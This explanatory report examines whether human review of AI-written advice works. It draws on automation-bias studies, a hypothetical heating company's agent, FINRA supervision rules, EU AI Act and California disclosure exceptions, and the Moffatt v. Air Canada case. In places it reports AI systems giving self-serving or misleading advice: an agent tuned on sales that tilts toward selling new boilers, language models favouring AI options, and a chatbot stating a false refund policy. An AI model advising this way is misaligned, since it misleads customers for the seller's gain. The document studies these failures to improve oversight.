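The simplest remedy is to have the employee decide before she sees the advice, and then let her change her mind. This doesn't make her immune to it. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates from tissue samples first, and the researchers measured how far the AI then moved them. The usual measure is

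$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}},$$

which is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. The average was 0.51. An expert who first estimated 40% and then saw the AI's 60% would typically settle on about 50%. The experts moved towards the AI whether this improved their estimate or made it worse, and they moved further under time pressure.

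Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), in which 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, compared with 75% when doctors used only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

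This counts against deciding first when the advice is good. The AI alone scored 87%, and the researchers hadn't planted any errors, so there was little bad advice for an independent first judgement to protect against. Deciding first also took 57 seconds longer per case, which could be chance. When the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was statistically significant. The doctors didn't seem to mind, and at least 95% in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work.

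When the doctors in the trial answered first, the AI could read their answers before giving its own, which spoiled the method. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A claims handler who got her own opinion back would take it for confirmation, so the software should hide her answer from the agent until the agent has given its own.

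A forced pause takes less work to build. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants either waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, made their own decision before seeing it, or had to click a button to see it. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, these three designs, taken together, reduced the share of people who chose it from 64% to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%. No design did detectably better than the others.

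Overall performance didn't improve, presumably because participants also used good suggestions less. Participants found these designs somewhat more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who also liked the designs less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the interventions that best reduce over-reliance often frustrate their users. For a handler with 100 claims a day, 30 seconds per claim adds up to 50 minutes, and she may well spend that time looking at something else.

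Many companies unintentionally make it harder to reject a recommendation than to approve it. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification, the system encourages approval. The heating company could ask for a one-line reason for both. That would also slow down easy claims, so it might ask only when the sum is large or the agent advises refusal.

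Another approach is to show several options with the reasons against each. Everett and colleagues' system did something similar, listing the possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each after both sides had answered. The researchers credit this design with improving the doctors' scores, because doctors using an ordinary chatbot on the same cases in the 2024 trial had gained almost nothing. However, this compares two separate trials, and every group in the new one had the list. Jain and colleagues' raters, who saw a case for and against each sentence, avoided over-reliance but weren't more accurate. The list also takes time to read, and an agent asked for objections to every option will find some even when the answer is obvious.

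A warning that singles out doubtful cases requires less reading. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 successor to the trial in Pakistan, gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the warning depends on the rating models detecting the error, and a green light on wrong advice could make matters worse.

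The main argument for adding a second human reader is that if two people each follow wrong advice 48% of the time, independently, both will follow it about 23% of the time. But they won't be independent if both have read the same recommendation, so the second reader should see the claim and the records but neither the agent's advice nor her colleague's decision. This roughly doubles the staff time, someone has to settle the disagreements, and experienced handlers may resent it. The company might therefore use it only for large claims that it is about to refuse.

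### Withholding advice to measure its effect

To measure how much its own agent influences its staff, the company can withhold the agent's advice from a random share of claims. If handlers refuse 12% of claims without the advice and 20% with it, the advice leads to eight more refusals per 100 claims. Engineers can then check whether refusals made with the advice are less often justified. Wilson and colleagues could detect the AI's influence only because they had also watched people choose without the AI.

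Withholding advice lowers accuracy somewhat when the advice is good. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 7 to 10 points lower without AI. If the drop were the same for claims, withholding advice on one in 20 would lower the average score by at most half a point. Those claims would probably also take longer.

Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help, though the researchers withheld advice on two decisions at random. Everyone then got advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, 38.2% switched to the recommended option with constant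 advice and 53.3% with selective advice. Among the others, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Accepting more suggestions wasn't necessarily an improvement, because each question had two good answers and the AI recommended the other one to anyone who had already picked one of them. The group with constant advice had also seen two such suggestions earlier, which may have irritated the confident participants. For the heating company, the lesson is to tell handlers that it withholds some advice as a test. If the company claimed that the agent gives advice only when it's useful, handlers might trust the remaining advice more than they should.

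### What an override rate hides

The override rate, the share of recommendations that employees reject, is easier to collect. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 warranty claims. In each office, the agent is right about 900 claims and wrong about 100, and employees reject 100 of its recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice accepted | 880 | 810 |
| Correct advice rejected | 20 | 90 |
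| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 960 | 820 |

Both offices have an override rate of 10%. In Office A, overrides raise the number of correct decisions from 900 to 960. Office B would have made more correct decisions by accepting every recommendation, since its handlers do no better than if they had overridden 10% at random. When the only choices are to pay or refuse, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

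Setting a target for the override rate would make things worse, because handlers who had to reject at least 10% of recommendations could do it the way Office B does. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the handlers may have stopped reading.

To fill in the table, the company needs to know which recommendations were right. An engineer could assess a random sample of claims without seeing the advice or the decision. The sample has to include refused claims, because a customer who is wrongly refused may never complain.

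Even the full table doesn't show which decisions the advice changed, because a handler who accepted it may have made the same decision without it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a standard experimental design that records a person's first judgement, shows them the advice, and then records their final decision. If the company did the same, it could count the claims in which a handler started with the right answer and gave it up after seeing the advice.

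### Advice to a customer who decides alone

The company can't ask the customer with the old boiler to do any of this, or send an engineer to assess every decision. But it can examine the advice before anyone receives it, starting with the rule the advice is based on.

Suppose a new boiler costs $3,200 and lasts 16 years, which is $200 a year, and would use $80 less gas a year than the old one. Leaving aside safety and interest, keeping the old boiler for another year is cheaper if its repairs cost less than $120. The agent should therefore recommend keeping the boiler if it estimates repairs at $60, and replacing it if it estimates them at $150.

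Either email would sound sensible, and a reviewer who read only one would have little reason to question the figure. But someone can check the assumption for every customer by comparing it once with the company's repair records. The rule also needs a condition that applies regardless of price, such as an engineer's inspection whenever a boiler has shut itself off.

If the company chooses between versions of its agent by how many boilers each one sells, it will end up with a version that recommends new boilers, even if nobody told it to. Customer ratings are flawed too, because a customer who already wants a new boiler may give five stars to an agent that agrees with her. When participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* moved from reading advice to picking an AI adviser for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards advisers whose decisions matched their own values. A better measure is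 what customers pay for heating and repairs over several years, although the company would have to wait for the results.

The heating company can test for a tilt much sooner by running the agent on many cases at once. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with open-ended questions about investments, studies, careers and start-ups. Options related to AI appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often they should appear, so the paper describes this result as prominence rather than bias. The heating company has a better basis for comparison, because it can ask engineers who earn nothing from sales which boilers they would replace.

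Suppose the engineers review 200 old cases and would replace the boiler in 60 of them. The agent recommends replacing 110. It agrees with the engineers on 140 cases, wrongly recommends a new boiler in 55 and wrongly recommends a repair in five. An agent with 30 mistakes in each direction would also agree on 140 cases, so the 70% agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two agents. The company can also change one fact that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name or the profit on a new boiler, and rerun the cases to see whether the advice changes.

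An organisation shouldn't decide whether an agent's advice is fair by asking the agent. *BiasLab* (2026) found that language models uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. It argues for evaluating AI advice on hiring before anyone uses it, and advises organisations not to rely on a model's own opinion about whether to adopt such tools.

Once the agent is in use, the company should compare outcomes across groups of customers. *Stanford Study* (Curry, 2026) reports on one such analysis, of the hiring platform Pymetrics, that found racial bias across millions of applications. The heating company could check whether older customers, or those in particular neighbourhoods, are advised to replace their boilers more often than others with boilers of the same age and condition. Without accounting for boiler age and condition, the figures could mislead, because poorer neighbourhoods may have older boilers.

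The company also needs to know whether customers follow the advice, and asking them how much they trust it isn't enough. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, after talking to a person, or without advice. Participants judged the AI more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an AI trying to persuade people raised donations. The effect of an agent that sells boilers could be closer to either result. To find out, the company could send a random sample of customers a neutral cost comparison instead of a recommendation, and compare how many in each group buy. Safety warnings would still go to everyone.

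The email can give the customer some of the protection that the claims handler gets from her employer. It can set out repair and replacement side by side, with the main reason against each, and disclose that the company earns more from a new boiler. A quote that stays valid for a month gives the customer time to think and to ask another firm that doesn't know what the agent advised. Nobody has tested this combination on boiler customers, and the company would probably lose some sales, including some to customers who needed a new boiler.

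## Who reviews, and who answers for the message

A reviewer who refuses to send the email about the boiler protects the customer only if her refusal stands. Her manager might send the draft anyway because the customer has been waiting since morning. Or the reviewer might approve drafts she doubts because refusals count against her. In either case, the company has paid for a review, and the customer gets the same email they would have received without it.

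### What makes a refusal count

A reviewer can only refuse a draft usefully if she knows enough about boilers to see that two shutdowns after a repair are a warning sign. She also needs time to check the draft, access to the service record and preferably to an engineer, and the authority to stop the message. She must not be worse off for stopping it.

A company can penalize a reviewer for refusing drafts without intending to. Suppose it expects each reviewer to check 100 safety answers a day at four minutes each, and a refusal takes another ten minutes because she has to call an engineer and write a note. If she refuses five harmful drafts, she loses 50 minutes and finishes about 12 reviews short, while a colleague who approves everything meets the target. The company could avoid this by not counting the extra time spent on refusals against her target.

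A reviewer's authority depends on who may overrule her. A manager worried about waiting times is the wrong person, so the company could let only a gas engineer overrule her safety refusals, and ask for a written reason. If engineers rarely overrule her refusals but managers often bypass them, she has no real authority.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the system, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

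Suppose a reviewer at the heating company has to approve 400 drafts a day and can't open the service records. The agent tells a customer that a leaking boiler is safe, and the log shows that she approved the email. Her manager may well discipline her. But she had one minute and nothing to check the claim against, so almost anyone in her place would have approved it, and her replacement will miss the next such error too. The review may even do harm if the company blames her and therefore doesn't fix the agent.

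### How brokers supervise their messages

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, has detailed rules on who must check what a firm writes to its customers. They are probably the most developed model for a company whose AI agent writes to people.

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written messages by audience. A message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a supervisor with the right FINRA registration (a "registered principal") must generally approve it before the firm uses it. A message to 25 or fewer retail investors is "correspondence", which the firm may review afterwards. Firms can also review some retail communications the way they review correspondence, including posts on interactive online forums and text that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services.

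FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a firm's procedures for reviewing correspondence to identify complaints, customers' instructions, messages about funds and securities, and messages on any other subject that requires review. The firm decides how much other correspondence to read based on risk. If it doesn't read everything before use, it must train its staff, document the training and check that they follow the procedures.

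The firm's records must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. Under Rule 3110, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The heating company's log, which records that a reviewer had an email open for forty seconds, would be poor evidence that she reviewed it.

The two rules cover the reviewer's own position unevenly:

| What the reviewer needs | What FINRA requires of the firm |
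| --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Reasonable efforts to ensure that supervisors are qualified by experience or training |
| Time | If one principal covers several offices, the firm must consider whether she has the time and capacity |
| Access to the facts | A record of where the statistics in a retail communication came from |
| Authority | Principals with the authority to carry out their supervisory duties |
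| No penalty | Supervisors who don't report to the people they supervise, or depend on them for their pay or job |

The required knowledge is specific to the subject of the message. In its published answers to firms, FINRA says that a principal registered only for investment companies and variable contracts is not allowed to approve a retail communication about a business development company, another kind of investment vehicle. Similarly, an employee who knows the heating company's billing system might not be qualified to approve advice about gas valves.

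Time and access get much less attention. The provision on time covers running several offices, not reading messages. A record of sources doesn't guarantee that the principal looked at them.

An AI agent can't cut anyone's salary, so the rule on pay should apply to the manager who runs the agent. He can cut salaries, and his bonus may depend on how quickly the agent answers customers. The heating company should therefore have its reviewers report to someone else. FINRA allows exceptions to its rule for very small firms and some senior executives if the firm documents why it can't comply.

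### What a qualified signature is worth

Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA, whose staff check them against its standards. A principal must approve each one before the firm files it, so these checks show how often a qualified person approved a message that FINRA later faulted.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) reports that, for 2023 to 2025, 24% of the 4,501 communications that firms filed before use were noncompliant, as were 10% of the 172,898 filed after use. In total, over 18,000 communications were noncompliant.

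This isn't a detection rate, because nobody counted the drafts that principals corrected or rejected. A noncompliant message wouldn't necessarily have harmed an investor. The gap between 24% and 10% is also weak evidence about whether filing before or after use is better. Firms in their first year, which generally have to file before use, accounted for 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant messages in that group. About 69% of their filings were noncompliant, so inexperience seems to matter more than timing.

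### AI-written messages and the 2026 proposal

FINRA said in May 2024 that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, added a section on agents. FINRA's *GenAI* warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or lack knowledge of the industry. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", keep logs of prompts and outputs, and track which version of a model they used and when. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, describes how firms use agents and notes that his observations create no new requirements.

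In July 2026 FINRA proposed a larger change, which would end the requirement that a principal approve nearly every promotional retail communication before use. Each firm would decide which categories need prior approval, taking into account eight factors, including the product's complexity, whether the message recommends an investment, whether it seems tailored to an individual, and past problems with similar messages.

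FINRA acknowledges that the current rule is hard to apply to AI-written text. An agent can write a lot of text quickly, and the kind of supervision a message needs depends on how many people receive it and whether it promotes anything.

The comment period on FINRA's proposed changes to Rule 2210 ended on 11 September 2026. Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* notes that any change would need a separate rule filing and approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Firms would remain fully responsible for messages that nobody had reviewed. On 15 October 2026, the SEC approved a different amendment to Rule 2210, on projected investment returns, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*.

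The proposal resembles the heating company's tiers, but the older threshold of 25 investors works poorly for an agent that writes each message afresh. A newsletter has a single text, so one approval covers every reader. An agent might recommend the same fund to 5,000 clients in 5,000 differently worded emails. Counted separately, each email looks like correspondence because it reaches one person. But if the model gets the fund's fees wrong, thousands of clients may get the same wrong figure. The heating company should therefore count how many customers receive advice on a subject, rather than how many receive the same words.

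FINRA's treatment of templates applies better to agents' messages. A firm needn't refile a template if it only updates the statistics or makes certain factual changes. The heating company's status updates would fit this description, but an agent's free prose wouldn't. Approving the agent's instructions isn't a substitute, because the same instructions can produce both a correct answer and a dangerous one.

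Staff training has no direct equivalent for an agent, but the company can test the agent, and test it again whenever it changes the model, since a new model may write differently. FINRA's proposed factors include the qualifications of the person who prepared a message. For AI-written messages, FINRA suggests that firms may look at the people who supervise or validate the tool. That is sensible, but someone qualified to test software may not know enough about a message's subject, such as boiler safety, to judge whether the message is correct.

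### Laws that lift a disclosure duty after review

FINRA's rules make review a duty. Some newer laws make it optional and offer the sender something in return.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required companies to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to TrustArc's summary, they don't have to disclose this if the text went through human review or editorial control first, and a person or an organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

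The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026 (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, human review means a substantive examination of the content, including fact-checking. Superficial, formal or automated checks don't qualify, so review by a second model doesn't meet the Article 50 exception, however many errors it catches. The person with editorial responsibility must be publicly identifiable.

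The exception also no longer applies if AI substantively changes the text after a person has approved it. The fingerprint check in the heating company's queue already guards against this.

A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 includes a commitment on human review and editorial control. The Commission considers the code adequate, but Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* notes that signing it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

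According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, matters of public interest include public health and consumer safety. If the heating company had customers in the EU, a help page about carbon monoxide could well fall under Article 50(4), though ordinary marketing copy usually wouldn't. An email about one customer's boiler probably wouldn't either, because the company doesn't publish it to inform the public.

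The email may fall under a different rule, Article 50(1), which requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 applied this rule to agents, including when they contact someone other than their user. The exception for reviewed text belongs to Article 50(4), so a company can't assume that it also covers an agent's conversations with customers.

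European and American rules can treat the same text differently. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm that publishes AI-generated market commentary on investment issues of public interest without substantive human review. In the EU, the firm would have to label the commentary, while FINRA's rules don't require a principal to approve general market commentary before use if it promotes nothing.

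Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has covered health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must state that AI generated it and give clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

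Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Like FINRA, California requires the reviewer to be qualified, but the statute doesn't define "reviewed". The EU guidelines require fact-checking but not a professional licence.

The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If they had been writing to real patients in California, every draft they read and reviewed could have gone out without the notice or the instructions for reaching a person, although a reply from their own doctor's office does give patients someone to contact.

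### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so having a human review the output doesn't exempt anyone from it. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

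These provisions nearly meet the conditions for a useful refusal. "Support" could reasonably include time and access to records, but neither article expressly protects a reviewer whose refusals annoy her manager.

The high-risk category includes AI systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It generally doesn't include systems that write customer-service email, because the category depends largely on a system's intended use rather than on the harm one sentence could do. The heating company's agent would therefore probably fall outside it, even when it gives advice about a dangerous boiler.

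These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### When a chatbot is wrong

A company can also be liable for a false message under ordinary law, whether or not anyone was supposed to review it. The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

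After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the same site stating that the airline didn't grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused his request.

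Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

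The sum was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning fits the heating company's false promise of a $5,000 refund, especially if the customer has already ordered a new boiler because of it. A link to the refund policy might not help the company. Similarly, FINRA doesn't let firms rely on a linked explanation to correct a statement in an investment message that is false on its face.

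By contrast, in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling money. The court's reasons included that ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, that the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent.

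The two cases had different outcomes and raised different legal issues, because one concerned careless advice to a customer and the other damage to someone's reputation. In both, it mattered whether the reader believed what the AI wrote. Moffatt spent money because he believed the chatbot, while the journalist checked and published nothing. A heating company would find it hard to argue that customers shouldn't believe its support emails, because they write to the company to get an answer they can use. With only a general warning that "AI can make mistakes", a customer wouldn't know which sentence to doubt.

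Neither case involved a reviewer. A company that had one could argue that it took reasonable care, but a log full of ten-second approvals might help the customer more than the company.

### Does the law reward nominal review?

One objection to laws such as AB 3030 and Article 50(4) is that a company can avoid labeling its text by having someone glance at each message and click "approve". At the heating company's rates, ten seconds of a reviewer's time costs about 8 cents, compared with $2 for a careful reading. If a regulator can't tell the two apart, companies can save money by choosing the glance, and readers lose the warning and get almost nothing in return.

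Green (2022) makes a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green argues that people often can't provide the oversight that policies require, so the policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable and shift responsibility onto the people operating them.

The main reply is that the exception in Article 50(4) requires someone to take responsibility as well as to review the text. If a false statement can come back to a named sender, the sender has a reason to check it. How strong that reason is depends on how much of the loss actually comes back. Suppose the company eventually bears a share $s$ of the loss from each harmful message. A careful reading is worth more to it than a glance when

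$$p \times (d_1 - d_0) \times L \times s > c_1 - c_0,$$

where $d_1$ and $c_1$ are the detection rate and cost of a careful reading, and $d_0$ and $c_0$ are those of a glance. The other symbols are as before. With the heating company's invented figures, a careful reader catches 60% of harmful errors. Suppose someone who glances catches 10%.

| Messages | Extra loss prevented by a careful reading | Share of the loss the company must bear |
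| --- | --- | --- |
| Promises and safety answers | $125 | 1.5% |
| Billing explanations | $2 | 96% |

So responsibility gives the company good reason to check its safety answers, even if it expects to pay for only a small fraction of the harm, but almost no reason to check its billing explanations carefully. A company that only wanted to avoid a label would just glance at the billing explanations.

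The reply is weaker when customers don't find out that a message was wrong. If a customer replaces her boiler on the agent's advice, she may never learn that a repair would have been enough. The company then bears none of her loss and may even profit from the sale. In that case $s$ is zero or negative, whether or not the advice carries someone's name.

FINRA's figures are also a reason not to expect too much from naming the reviewer. Firms must name the approving principal in every filing, yet thousands of filings were noncompliant. There might have been more without the names, but FINRA has no comparison group to test this.

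Article 50(4) allows a legal person to hold editorial responsibility, so the company can name itself instead of the reviewer. This is usually better, because publishing the reviewer's name would expose her to blame for decisions about staffing and targets that she didn't make. Inside the company, a manager who controls the reviewers' time, access and pay should answer for the results. The log still needs the reviewer's name, so that the company can ask her what she saw and find out why she missed an error.

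Regulators could discourage nominal review by asking companies for evidence that their review works. Green similarly proposes that governments should have to show that human oversight is effective before relying on it. Regulators could ask a company that wanted to drop a label for its reviewers' results on planted errors, their average reading time and the number of their refusals that managers overruled. This would cost small companies more per message than large ones, and companies could make the planted errors too easy. But it would be hard to present a reviewer who catches three of 100 planted errors as a safeguard, even if the log shows that a person approved each email.
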